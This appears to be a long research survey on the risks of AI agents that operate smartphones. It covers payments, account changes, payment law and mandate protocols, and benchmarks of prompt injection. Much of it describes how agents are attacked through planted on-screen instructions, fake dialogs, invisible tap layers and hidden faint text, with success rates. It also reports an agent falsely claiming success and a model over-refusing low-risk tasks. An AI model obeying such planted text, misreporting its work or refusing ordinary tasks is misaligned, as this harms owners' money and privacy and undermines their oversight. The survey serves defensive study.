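The owner's request and the agent's actions can reveal personal data even when the screenshots contain none. If the owner asks for a ride to a fertility clinic, a filter can replace the clinic's name and address, but the provider may still learn the purpose of the trip from the rest of the request. *PAAC* (2026), which also divides work between phone and cloud, explicitly does not protect against this kind of disclosure. Its cloud model may receive a placeholder marked BALANCE or RENT, because it needs the type of value to reason about the task.

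Small clues can also be combined across screenshots and sessions. CAPED judges each screenshot separately, so an observer may still connect a face or a place that appears in several of them. PrivacyGuard's protection applies within a single session and does not prevent a provider from linking sessions.

Both systems assume the provider follows the normal procedure but may try to learn from the data it receives. They also assume the phone itself is secure, so neither protects an owner whose phone an attacker already controls.

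Masking the model's view doesn't limit what the agent shares with apps and other people. If the agent enters PHONE#1 in an optional phone number box, the phone will supply the real digits to the shop. If a planted instruction led the agent to send PHONE#1 to a stranger, the stranger would receive the real number too. Masking also doesn't prevent mistaken or harmful actions that involve no secret, such as ordering the wrong number of items or sending cars to an ex-partner's door. Yuan and Li leave it to the agent's own software to decide whether an action is appropriate.

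## Payments, purchases and account changes made by an agent

An agent can spend its owner's money without seeing a card number, because ride and shopping apps already store the card. Masking sensitive data in screenshots therefore does little to prevent a wrong payment. The cost of a wrong payment depends largely on how soon someone notices it, since the owner can often cancel it easily at first but perhaps not at all a minute later.

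### The stages of a payment

Suppose the owner asks an agent to send Anna $40 for dinner. The agent first opens a payment app and chooses the payee and amount by picking Anna from the contacts and typing 40. It then authorises the payment by tapping "Send" and passing any check the app makes, such as a PIN. Finally, the payment settles, meaning the money moves from the owner's account to Anna's.

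An agent has the most chances to make a mistake while it is choosing the details of a payment or purchase. It may pick the wrong one of two contacts named Anna, enter the wrong amount, or accept a tip that the app suggests. No money has been spent at this stage, and the agent or the owner can still correct the mistake. However, Google warns that if Gemini prepares an order and the owner doesn't complete it, the items may remain in the cart, and the owner might accidentally buy them with the next order.

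Authorising a payment commits it, and an agent can do this too early or too often. If an agent such as Qwen-UI-Agent enters the amount and taps "Send" in one batch of actions, the money leaves before the model has seen what amount the app's field actually shows. If a slow app still shows the "Send" button several seconds after the tap, the agent may conclude that the tap failed, tap again and pay twice.

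Whether the owner can recover the money depends on how the agent paid. With a card, a shop often reserves the money first and collects it later, so a quick cancellation can stop the charge. After that, the shop can give a refund, or the card issuer can reverse the charge if the owner disputes it successfully. Bank transfers are harder to reverse. Banks in the euro area have had to offer instant transfers since October 2025, and these arrive within ten seconds. The owner then usually needs the recipient's agreement to get the money back, even if the agent paid the wrong person.

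### Stored cards and one-time codes

With a stored card, a single tap both chooses a purchase and authorises the payment. In the ride app, "Confirm ride" accepts the fare and charges the card, often without a PIN or password. The owner gave permission months ago by saving the card. This is convenient for a person, who looks at the fare before tapping, but if an agent gets the fare or the terminal wrong, the app still charges the card immediately.

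Google tries to leave the final step of a purchase to the owner, so Gemini may pause and ask them to enter payment details or finalise the transaction. But Google also warns that Gemini could mistakenly complete a purchase without permission, so the owner can't rely on the pause. *Gemini can now tap into Google Wallet to help manage your money* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Gemini gained access to Google's payment app in November.

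A one-time code adds little protection if the agent can read it in a notification and enter it, because the bank then receives a correct code even if the owner hasn't looked at the phone. The message often states the amount and the shop so that the customer can spot an error, but that check is also lost if the agent copies only the code. A fingerprint scan is safer because the agent can't supply the owner's finger, although the owner can still approve a payment without reading the details.

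### Changes to accounts

A wrong change to an account may go unnoticed for much longer than a wrong payment, which usually shows up on a bank statement within days. For example, if an agent orders groceries for the phone owner's mother and saves her address as the default, the owner may not notice until their next parcel goes to her house.

Changes to passwords and recovery details can do more damage. Many services send password-reset links to a recovery email address or phone number, so whoever controls either one can take over the account. If an agent mistypes a new recovery address, the owner may discover the error only after forgetting the password, when the reset link goes to a stranger or to nobody. An attacker who gets an agent to change the address can lock the owner out and spend money with any card stored in the account.

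Google's Gemini may hand control to the owner for signing in or creating an account, but for a change such as a new delivery address it aims only to ask for confirmation. Google names a changed delivery address as one possible result of a planted instruction.

### Testing whether agents hold back

In *MobileSafetyBench*, Lee, Hahm and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents hold back when an action could do harm. They ran agents on an emulated Pixel 7 phone with 13 apps, including an imitation bank, an imitation social network and an app for practising stock trading. At each step the agent received a screenshot and a text description of the on-screen elements. Most tasks were limited to 15 steps. For some tasks the agent also had shortcuts, such as single commands to open the bank app or set a new phone password.

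The benchmark has 250 tasks, 50 of which contain planted instructions. The other 200 are everyday tasks, half low-risk and half high-risk. Ten people rated how much harm would follow if an agent carried out each everyday task, from 1 (negligible) to 4 (severe), and tasks that averaged above 2 counted as high-risk.

Some tasks share the same instruction and differ only in what is on the phone. In one pair, the user asks the agent to share a picture from the Photos app over Bluetooth. The picture is harmless in the low-risk version and shows credit card details in the high-risk version. An agent that considers only the instruction can't tell the two versions apart.

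A program checks the phone's state and the agent's actions, then calculates how often the agent completed its tasks and how often it refused. Asking the user for consent counts as a refusal and ends the test. A good agent therefore completes the low-risk tasks and either refuses the high-risk ones or asks for consent first.

GPT-4o completed 82% of the low-risk tasks, but it also completed 60% of the high-risk ones and refused only 31%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64% of the high-risk tasks and completed 73% of the low-risk ones. Phi-4 refused 67% of the high-risk tasks, but it also refused 73% of the low-risk ones. GPT-5 had the best balance between refusing high-risk tasks and completing low-risk ones, but no model refused more than 70% of the high-risk tasks. The newest models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how often models from late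 2026 would refuse.

All ten models in this comparison had a prompt that required them to write down possible dangers before each action. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o refused 6% of 50 high-risk tasks. It refused 10% when the prompt included a list of safety rules, and 36% when it also had to write down the dangers. With this last prompt, it still completed 82% of the low-risk tasks, compared with 84% under the ordinary prompt.

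Models that reason at length before answering did better but were slow. On tasks without images, OpenAI's o1 refused 61% of the high-risk tasks with the ordinary prompt and 86% with the safety prompt. It took roughly 18 to 25 seconds per step and GPT-5 took about 18, compared with about 5 for GPT-4o.

Models' failure to recognise danger explains only part of the problem. When Lee and colleagues showed GPT-4o the risky content on its own and asked what kind of risk it posed, the model identified the risk in 92% of the high-risk tasks, but when it acted as an agent with the safety prompt, it refused only 36% of them. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising private screens and warning the user about them.

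### Private information and money in MobileSafetyBench

In 15 of the 50 original high-risk scenarios, the danger involved private information. Some agents occasionally mishandled private text, such as a Google verification code or a password. Many agents failed more often when the information was in a picture, such as a photo of a credit card or a confidential document. These failures can also cause financial harm, because someone who receives a verification code can use it to get into an account.

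The benchmark has finance apps, but Lee and colleagues sort its risks into unethical activity, offensive content, bias and private information, with no category for financial loss. If the task were to send Anna $40, an agent that sent $400 would probably get the same score as one that never found the "Send" button, since neither completed the task. The clearest financial failures come from the tests with planted instructions, in which agents started stock trades that the user hadn't requested.

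*BeSafe-Bench* (2026) covers this kind of loss more directly. Its phone-agent tasks deal with harm from ambiguity, misunderstanding and bad decisions, and one category is the loss of money or property through unauthorised transactions or mismanagement.

### Payments and deletions in MobileGym

MobileSafetyBench mainly shows whether an agent will act. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents can complete payments and other operations that are hard to undo. It used a simulated phone in a web browser, so no real money moved. Seven of its 14 high-risk tasks were payment operations, such as transferring money, linking a bank card and renewing a subscription. The other seven included registering and deactivating accounts, deleting messages or data, and making large transfers, so the two groups overlap somewhat.

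| Model | All 14 tasks completed | Payment tasks | Other high-risk tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 64.3% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.7% | 28.6% | 42.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 35.7% | 0.0% | 71.4% |
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 16.1% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 12.5% | 10.7% | 14.3% |

The percentages are imprecise because they come from few attempts. The researchers ran Gemini twice, and its 64.3% is 9 of 14 payment attempts. They ran Doubao and Qwen once each, so one task changes either model's payment score by 14 percentage points.

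Wu, Hao and colleagues inspected the runs and found no explicit refusals. They conclude that frontier models carry out irreversible operations on request "with high success and no intrinsic caution gating". The claim about high success fits Gemini much better than the other two large models. Doubao completed 52.0% of the tasks in the main benchmark but none of the seven payments. It didn't explicitly refuse the payments, so it was probably unable to complete them.

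The lack of refusals is less alarming than it sounds, because the user had asked for each operation. If the owner tells an agent to pay the rent or close an old account, a refusal is just a failure to help. A careful assistant might instead confirm the recipient and the amount before tapping "Send", but the three large models could not do this in the test. The researchers had left out the action for asking the user a question, although the models could still give up on a task. The results therefore show that the models will attempt a payment on request, but not whether they would have checked the details first if they could.

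MobileSafetyBench gives better evidence that agents lack caution. On its high-risk tasks, which people had rated as harmful, GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt almost never refused or asked for consent, even though agents could ask with a single command.

For an owner who wants the payment made, the failed attempts matter more than the missing refusals. Gemini failed in 5 of its 14 attempts at payment tasks. Getting stuck before paying and paying the wrong person both count as failures, but only the second loses the owner's money. Gemini also wrongly reported success in 34.0% of its runs across the whole benchmark, so an owner who is told that the rent has been paid may not learn otherwise until the landlord complains.

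### Who bears the loss

Google tells owners, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes and unexpected purchases. That statement concerns only the owner and Google. Payment law determines what the owner's bank must refund, and lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules with people in mind.

In the United States, Regulation E limits what customers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts, including debit card payments, if they report the transfers in time. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the customer initiates it "without actual authority" and the customer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer has given a card, code or other means of access, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it.

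It isn't obvious how this applies to an agent. An owner who lets an agent use a signed-in bank app has arguably given it the means of access, but the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A bank could also argue that the agent is the owner's tool, so the owner initiated the transfer. That argument seems strongest when the agent carries out a real request badly. If the owner asked the agent to pay Anna and it sent ten times the requested amount, the bank would probably call the payment authorised. The owner has a better case if the agent paid someone without being asked.

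A separate rule limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Under this rule, a payment counts as authorised if the person making it had implied or apparent authority, which may make it harder to dispute a purchase by an agent that the owner set up to shop.

In the European Union, the Payment Services Directive requires two independent forms of proof for most electronic payments, such as possession of the phone and a PIN or fingerprint. For a remote payment, the bank must also link the authentication code to a specific amount and payee, and show both to the customer. If either changes, the code stops working. This protects against software that alters a payment after approval, but not against an agent that chose the wrong payee, because the code will be linked to that payee. The customer has to catch the error by reading the name, and can't do so if the agent enters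 the code without showing them the payment.

Banks can also skip this check for some payments, including many under €30 and those to payees the customer has marked as trusted. People are likely to give small, routine purchases like these to an agent.

European banks must refund unauthorised payments, though the customer may have to cover up to €50 of the loss. A grossly negligent customer can lose the whole amount, and a bank might argue that letting an agent read one-time codes is gross negligence. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the customer if they don't match. This should catch a mistyped account number if the agent heeds the warning or passes it on. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that requires banks to refund customers tricked by fraudsters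 posing as the bank.

### Signed payment mandates

In many of these disputes, the bank and the shop have no record of what the owner asked for. They can see that someone paid $400 from the owner's phone, but not that the owner had told the agent to pay $40. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, points out that payment systems assume a human is present at checkout. They offer little support for delegating authority to software or for proving what the user intended.

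A signed payment mandate provides such a record. It is a digital statement of what the user has authorised an agent to buy, with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later changes. The agent sends the mandate to the shop and the payment companies, whose software checks it before the purchase goes through.

Google developed one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how a purchase works when the owner is present.

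1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed record of the items and the price, called the checkout.
2. The agent passes the checkout to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and doesn't use a language model. The owner sees the exact order there and approves it, which produces a signed checkout mandate and a signed payment mandate.
3. The company that holds the owner's card details checks the payment mandate. If it is valid, the company releases a payment credential for this purchase.
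4. The shop checks that the checkout mandate matches the order it signed. Its payment processor then checks that the credential is for the same order, and takes the payment.

Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, a short code calculated from the checkout's contents. If the agent changed the price or the number of items after the owner approved them, the hash would no longer match and the purchase would fail. UCP is a shopping protocol that works with AP2. Its documentation, *AP2 Mandates*, explains that the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

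The hash also lets the shop and the payment companies confirm they have the same order without listing the items in the payment mandate. AP2 requires shops to use a type of signature that differs each time, even for identical orders, so that nobody can work out the order by hashing likely baskets and comparing the results.

A trusted surface would have given the owner a chance to notice, before paying, that Ying and colleagues' agent was about to order two copies instead of three. But AP2 can't make the owner read the screen. According to its specification, an ordinary checkout can also often do the same job when the user approves the final order.

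### Buying when the owner is absent

Mandates are more useful when the owner isn't there to approve the order. Suppose the owner wants two concert tickets for less than $200 in total, and they go on sale at three in the morning. The owner signs two "open" mandates in advance that set these limits. Each mandate names the agent's cryptographic key so that another agent can't use the mandate. AP2 recommends that each mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

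When the tickets go on sale, the agent assembles the order, uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact purchase, and sends them with the open mandates. The shop and the company holding the card details then use ordinary code to compare the order with the limits that apply to it. They reject the purchase if the tickets cost $250, regardless of what the agent has concluded about the owner's wishes.

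This protection depends on the limits being right. If the owner forgets to specify the date, the agent can buy tickets for the wrong night and the purchase will pass every check. The agent also drafts the mandates, so it may write its own misunderstanding into them, which the owner has to spot before signing. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for a vacation under $3,000. The customer has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it. The new standard it describes records the terms an agent accepted and halts riskier choices until a person approves them.

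An agent might also try to use the same open mandates for two purchases. AP2 forbids the agent to present open mandates again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the shop and the payment companies would need to check for repeated use themselves rather than rely on the agent to follow this rule.

If a dispute arises, the mandates and receipts can show what the owner approved and what each company received. AP2 doesn't specify how banks and shops should use this evidence or who should pay. A clear record could also count against the owner, for instance by proving that they had approved two copies.

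### Where the standards stand

Companies are still developing standards for agent payments. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, on 28 April 2026 Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which added purchases made while the owner is absent. Google also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance so that no single company would control it. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the alliance is also receiving Verifiable Intent, a compatible standard that Google developed with Mastercard to keep a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised.

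The FIDO Alliance is using both contributions as a starting point for its own specifications. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payments. Another group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users can delegate actions to agents and how to tell an agent's actions from the user's own.

EMVCo, the technical body that manages the specifications for chip cards, has also released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that it would let the companies involved in a card payment find out what the consumer had authorised. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, describes work to make the competing systems compatible. That work will probably matter for some time,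 since PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026).

These standards don't protect purchases made outside them. Mandates work only if the shop and the payment companies check them, but a phone agent can use a shop's ordinary app even if no one checks for a mandate. When the agent taps "Buy" there with a stored card, the shop receives an order from the owner's account and phone, with no mandate to compare it with.

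## Malicious instructions placed on the screen

An outsider can misuse a phone agent's access to cards, messages and accounts by putting text where the agent will read it, without stealing a password. Suppose the owner asks the agent to find a restaurant's address in their messages and book a ride there. The inbox also holds a message from an unknown number asking for the owner's latest verification code. A person would probably ignore the request, but an agent may treat it as part of the task and send the code.

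### Why an agent can mistake content for a command

The model receives both the owner's request and the text on the screen as ordinary language, and nothing reliably marks which words are the owner's instructions and which are just information from a stranger. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Not an A11y* that current agents treat text they happen to encounter as trusted instructions. Screenshots make the problem worse because a model that sees only pixels can't reliably tell an app's own buttons from a comment that another user wrote, as Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRAGE*.

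Many tasks depend on instructions on the screen, so an agent can't ignore them all. Its owner may want it to follow the steps on a check-in page or buy what a friend has asked for in a chat. The agent therefore has to judge which instructions belong to the task, and an attacker can write one that appears to belong. Pop-ups are also hard to judge. According to *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Android gives these agents no trusted sign that distinguishes a genuine system dialog from one drawn by another app.

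Once a planted instruction enters the model's history of earlier steps, it can keep influencing the model for the rest of the task, even after the message has left the screen.

### Where outsiders can write

People can put content on many parts of a phone's screen without touching the phone. They can send a text message or an email, review a product, list something for sale, publish a web page or buy an advert. A calendar invitation or an invoice can stay on the phone for days before an agent opens it.

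Guo and colleagues added malicious text to reviews, comments, posts and profiles in screenshots from ten apps. Across 1,111 altered screenshots, five models chose the attacker's action 23% to 30% of the time. The average rate was highest for Amazon, at 43%, and lowest for TikTok, at 20%. Realistic-looking text was no more likely to succeed than clumsy text, so a filter that looks for visual oddities would miss many attacks. Each test covered one action on one screenshot, so the study measured wrong taps rather than actual harm.

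An attacker with an app on the phone can also send notifications and, if the owner has given the app permission, draw pop-ups over other apps. If the app is an unofficial copy of a popular one, its maker can show any dialog inside it. An app can also send the agent text that doesn't appear on the display by putting it only in the accessibility tree.

Deivasigamani and colleagues planted instructions in notifications, pop-ups, web pages, calendar entries, notes, contacts and hidden parts of the accessibility tree. The agent was doing an ordinary task, such as summarising a grocery list, and the planted instructions were usually to look up the phone's build number and report it. An agent called MobileRun did what the attacker wanted in 82.2% of trials with the model Gemma 4 and 54.4% with Qwen3.6. Another agent, Mobile-Use, did so in 75.0% of trials with Gemma 4 and 15.0% with Qwen3.6. The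 build number is harmless, but to fetch it the agent had to leave its task and open the phone's settings, which the owner hadn't asked for.

### What the attacks do

Some attacks mislead the agent without giving it any instructions, for example by showing it a fake login page. When Zhang and colleagues showed a fake WeChat login page to five open-source agents, every agent typed in the owner's details in all 20 trials. Another app can also interfere with a tap by placing an invisible layer over a button, or by opening a pop-up after the agent has chosen where to tap but before it taps.

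The consequences of an attack depend on what the agent can access. A successful attack can stop the agent from finishing its task, or make it send private data to a stranger, change an account or spend money, as with the unrequested stock trades in MobileSafetyBench. The harm can also spread beyond the phone, because many research agents run on a computer connected to it. Zhang and colleagues found that text on the phone's screen could make four of the five agents run an attacker's command on that computer.

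### AgentScan: eleven ways to attack nine agents

Wu and colleagues built a testing tool called AgentScan to attack the nine agents whose workings they had analysed. Five were open-source research agents, which all used GPT-4o. The other four were commercial products, which the researchers anonymised.

The researchers installed test apps on real phones and gave the agents everyday tasks, such as sending a message. The apps then interfered at chosen moments, for example just before a tap. If a tap went to the wrong place, the phone opened a page confirming that the attack had worked. The researchers ran ten trials per agent for attacks on the model or the screen.

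| Attack | Open-source agents affected (of 5) | Commercial agents affected (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request typed to the agent | 5 | 0 |
| Malformed text that confuses the model | 5 | 0 |
| Planted instruction on the screen | 5 | 1 |
| Fake button or text box | 5 | 1 |
| Invisible layer that intercepts taps | 5 | 2 |
| Pop-up just before a tap | 5 | 2 |
| Interference with the accessibility tree | 3 | 4 |
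| Lookalike app icon | 3 | 0 |
| App that copies another app's internal name | 0 | 4 |
| App that intercepts links meant for another app | 0 | 4 |
| Private data left in system logs | 0 | 3 |

An agent counts as vulnerable to an attack if the attack worked on it at least once. Each agent was vulnerable to between four and eight of the attacks, 6.3 on average. Wu and colleagues write that invisible layers and pop-ups worked on every agent, but their detailed results show that each worked on seven of the nine. Two of the open-source agents could not be tested with lookalike icons, copied names and intercepted links.

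Which attacks worked depended heavily on how the agent read the screen. One commercial agent could read either screenshots or the accessibility tree. With screenshots, planted instructions worked in 8 of 10 trials and interference with the accessibility tree worked in 2. With the tree, planted instructions never worked, but interference worked in 9 of 10 trials. Comparing the two sources might therefore catch some attacks that would fool an agent using only one.

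AgentScan counts many small deceptions as successes, including a tap that only opened the researchers' page. But planted text also made an agent called AppAgent reset the test phone to its factory settings. In another demonstration, a combination of attacks led Mobile-Agent-v2 to enter a bank password from its memory into a fake page. The researchers then added stricter checks to Mobile-Agent-v2, including a check of the screen just before each action. After that, attacks using pop-ups and invisible layers no longer worked, and planted instructions worked in 2 of 10 trials instead of all 10.

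### GhostEI-Bench: pop-ups and fake messages

AgentScan used the same model in all the open-source agents, so its results are of little use for comparing models. *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models using 110 test cases in 14 apps on an Android emulator. In 75 cases, a pop-up or a fake text-message notification interrupted the agent during its task. Some of these led to imitation websites designed to collect the user's details. In another 24 cases, the user made a harmful request, and the remaining 11 tested whether the agent mishandled sensitive information already on the phone.

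GhostEI-Bench uses a language model to judge whether an attack fully or partly succeeded, based on the record of the agent's actions and the screenshots rather than the phone's final state. This can catch an agent that was deceived but did no lasting damage, though the model may misinterpret what happened.

The vulnerability rate is the share of cases in which the attack at least partly succeeded. It leaves out cases in which the agent failed its task without being deceived. A case can count as both a completed task and a successful attack. All models in the table ran in the same agent, Mobile-Agent-v2.

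| Model | Tasks completed | Attacks at least partly successful | Failures without deception | Vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 12 | 37 | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 36 | 20 | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 42 | 29 | 40 | 41.4% |
| GPT-5-chat (preview) | 50 | 35 | 26 | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (preview) | 35 | 34 | 42 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 45 | 28 | 54.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 43 | 32 | 55.1% |

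GPT-5 completed the most tasks and was also the hardest to deceive, so an agent can be both capable and resistant to attacks. Across models, interruptions during the task deceived agents more often than the other two kinds of test. Attacks involving fraud and disinformation succeeded most often, at rates above 45% for several agents.

### MobileWorldSafety: instructions inside ordinary content

Unlike a pop-up that interrupts a task, an instruction inside an email may be part of what the owner asked the agent to read. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 142 tasks in 13 Android apps, also on an emulator. The user's request was always harmless, but the researchers planted malicious instructions in messages, web pages, social posts, stored files, calendar entries and data returned by outside software tools.

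Each task has a harm defined in advance, such as an email arriving at the attacker's address. A program checks the phone's final state for that harm. If it occurred, the attack counts as successful even if the agent also completed the owner's task. When the final state doesn't show whether the harm occurred, a language model judges from the record of the run. The model agreed with human reviewers in 92.1% of 76 such cases.

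The attack rate excludes tasks in which the agent never reached the planted instruction:

$$\text{attack rate} = \frac{\text{attacks fully or partly carried out}}{\text{all tasks} - \text{tasks where the agent never reached the instruction}}$$

For Gemini 3 Pro, this is 87 / (142 − 12), or 66.9%.

| Model | Never reached the instruction | Attacks fully or partly carried out | Resisted and completed the task | Attack rate |
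|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 87 | 39 | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18 | 64 | 58 | 51.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 58 | 51 | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 57 | 53 | 47.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 36 | 47 | 54 | 44.3% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 36 | 42 | 40.4% |

Attacks meant to make the agent disclose sensitive data, write false information or disrupt the phone, for example by deleting data or changing settings, often succeeded on most of the models. Attacks meant to cause financial loss succeeded much less often, except on Gemini 3 Pro. GhostEI-Bench found high fraud rates, and the results may differ because an agent can fall for a fraudulent page without any money moving. Agents were also less likely to reveal a person's location or spread harmful content.

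Instructions in data from software tools worked least often. Those in emails and text messages worked well against all four general-purpose models, perhaps because people normally expect an assistant to act on messages addressed to them.

Chen, Li and colleagues also tried telling the model to treat content on the phone as untrusted. This lowered Qwen3.5's attack rate from 51.6% to 37.0%, but the number of tasks in which it resisted the attack and then failed to finish rose from 2 to 20. Adding a scanner for planted instructions and a check before each action lowered the attack rate only to 35.7%. The scanner was good at spotting blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions but had more trouble with text that fitted the task, such as a plausible change to the recipient of an email.

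### Text that a person cannot see

Watching the agent work helps an owner catch these attacks only if the owner can see everything in the screenshots the model receives. Zhang and colleagues showed that a screenshot can contain text too faint for a person to notice, as well as text in areas hidden by the phone's rounded corners or camera cutout, so the screen would look ordinary to the owner.

Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read the faint text in at least 18 of every 20 trials. The text was harmless, so the test doesn't show how often models obey hidden text. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) calls this mismatch between what people and agents see "human–agent UI desynchronization" and notes that agents can also read hidden descriptions of on-screen elements.

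An owner watching the screen can still notice a strange action, such as the agent closing the ride app and opening a message to a stranger. But the owner would have to intervene before the action takes effect, with no warning and no visible reason for what the agent is doing. Looking through the screenshots later may not help either, since the faint text is just as hard to see there.

Hidden text can also undermine confirmation requests. Many agents require the owner's approval only for actions that the model classifies as sensitive. If hidden text makes a payment look routine, the agent may make it without approval. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend basing confirmation on what the action does rather than on how the model interprets the screen.

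### Why a low attack rate can be misleading

An agent that fails to reach a message can't obey an instruction inside it. If researchers count that run as safe, an incapable agent looks secure. In MobileWorldSafety, MAI-UI-8B never reached the planted instruction in 53 of the 142 tasks. Counting such failures as safe would lower its attack success rate from 40.4% to 25.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro's would fall only from 66.9% to 61.3%.

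Excluding these runs makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the problem. A weak agent may reach only the easier planted instructions and then lack the skill to carry them out. Many attacks require several correct steps in another app, as ordinary tasks do.

GhostEI-Bench and MobileWorldSafety also score cautious agents differently. If an agent notices an attack and stops without finishing its task, MobileWorldSafety counts the attack as resisted. GhostEI-Bench generally leaves such a run out of the calculation, which raises the vulnerability rate. With GhostEI-Bench's method, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate in MobileWorldSafety would be about 52% instead of 47.5%. Because of differences like this, and because one benchmark uses mostly pop-ups and the other ordinary content, their percentages can't be safely compared.

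*MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents miss planted content altogether, using 83 attacks in 12 apps. When a person with security experience chose where to plant each attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 13.3% of them and a smaller model, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, missed 22.9%. When the researchers instead planted the attacks along the route each agent had taken in an earlier run, the figures fell to 4.8% and 6.0%.

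### What newer models changed

Newer models resist some familiar attacks much better, but greater ability has not consistently made them safer. GPT-5's vulnerability rate in GhostEI-Bench was less than a third of GPT-4o's. In MobileWorldSafety, however, Gemini 3 Pro, the most capable of the Gemini 3 models, had the highest attack rate at 66.9%, compared with 57.9% for Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning and 51.2% without it. Reasoning led Flash to partly carry out some attacks in situations where it got stuck without it.

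Jin and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can resist old attacks and still be vulnerable to ones adapted to it. When they reused attacks from earlier benchmarks, changing only details such as names, 6.8% succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the others probably failed because their text didn't suit the new app. The success rate rose to 85.1% when software rewrote each attack in response to what the agent did, with up to 15 attempts per task. An attacker usually couldn't practise on the victim's phone, but could do so on their own copy of the same agent.

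The adapted attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 88.9% of tests aimed at disclosing data, 91.7% of those aimed at unauthorised changes or messages, and 75.0% of those aimed at stopping the agent from completing its task. The last figure may be too high, because in some tests any failed task counted as a successful attack, and the agent completed only 54.6% of tasks when it was not under attack. The overall rate also overstates how often an attack would cause real harm, because in 39 of the 83 tests the attack counted as successful if the agent merely tapped "Accept" on a fake dialog.

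A capable agent can also make an attack harder to notice. On tasks it could normally complete, Gemini 3.1 Pro still did what the owner asked after 68.1% of successful attacks on data or accounts, compared with 46.4% for GUI-Owl. An owner who asked for a ride would see it arrive and have little reason to check whether the agent had also messaged a stranger.

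## Checking each action before it is carried out

A planted instruction or a misread fare does the phone's owner no harm until the agent takes an action that commits the owner, such as tapping "Confirm ride". The owner can stop that action, and so can a guardrail, a separate program or model that checks each action the agent proposes before the phone performs it.

### When Gemini asks and when it hands over

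Gemini may hand control to the owner for passwords, payment details and final purchases, but for a new delivery address it is meant only to ask for confirmation. According to Google, it is also meant to ask before sending a message, such as one to a driver. If the owner agrees, Gemini takes the action itself. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Gemini stops just before checkout. In the ride app, Gemini would choose the terminal and the fare, and the owner would tap "Confirm ride".

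Handing over is the safer of the two because the agent never takes the committing action. Google guarantees neither, and tells owners that monitoring tasks is "the most important way to protect against risk". The owner can open a live view, stop the task or take over at any time. But Gemini works in the background so that its owner can do something else, so an owner who watches every tap gains little from it.

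### How well people check

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that most current agents work from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result, which is too late to stop a payment.

People also check less carefully when they have delegated a task. *Are You Sure?* (2026) argues that their main concern changes from whether something is safe to whether it is done. Someone who would distrust a stranger's message may accept the same request from their own agent.

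Asking for approval more often can make people check requests less carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guardrail that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person is tired and used to tapping "Approve", so a malicious request is more likely to get through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity and Anthropic regard this approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause it.

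Even an attentive person may lack the information they need to judge an action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

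To measure how much the display matters, the researchers had 80 volunteers approve or deny agents' requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
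| Details, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the action's overall effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

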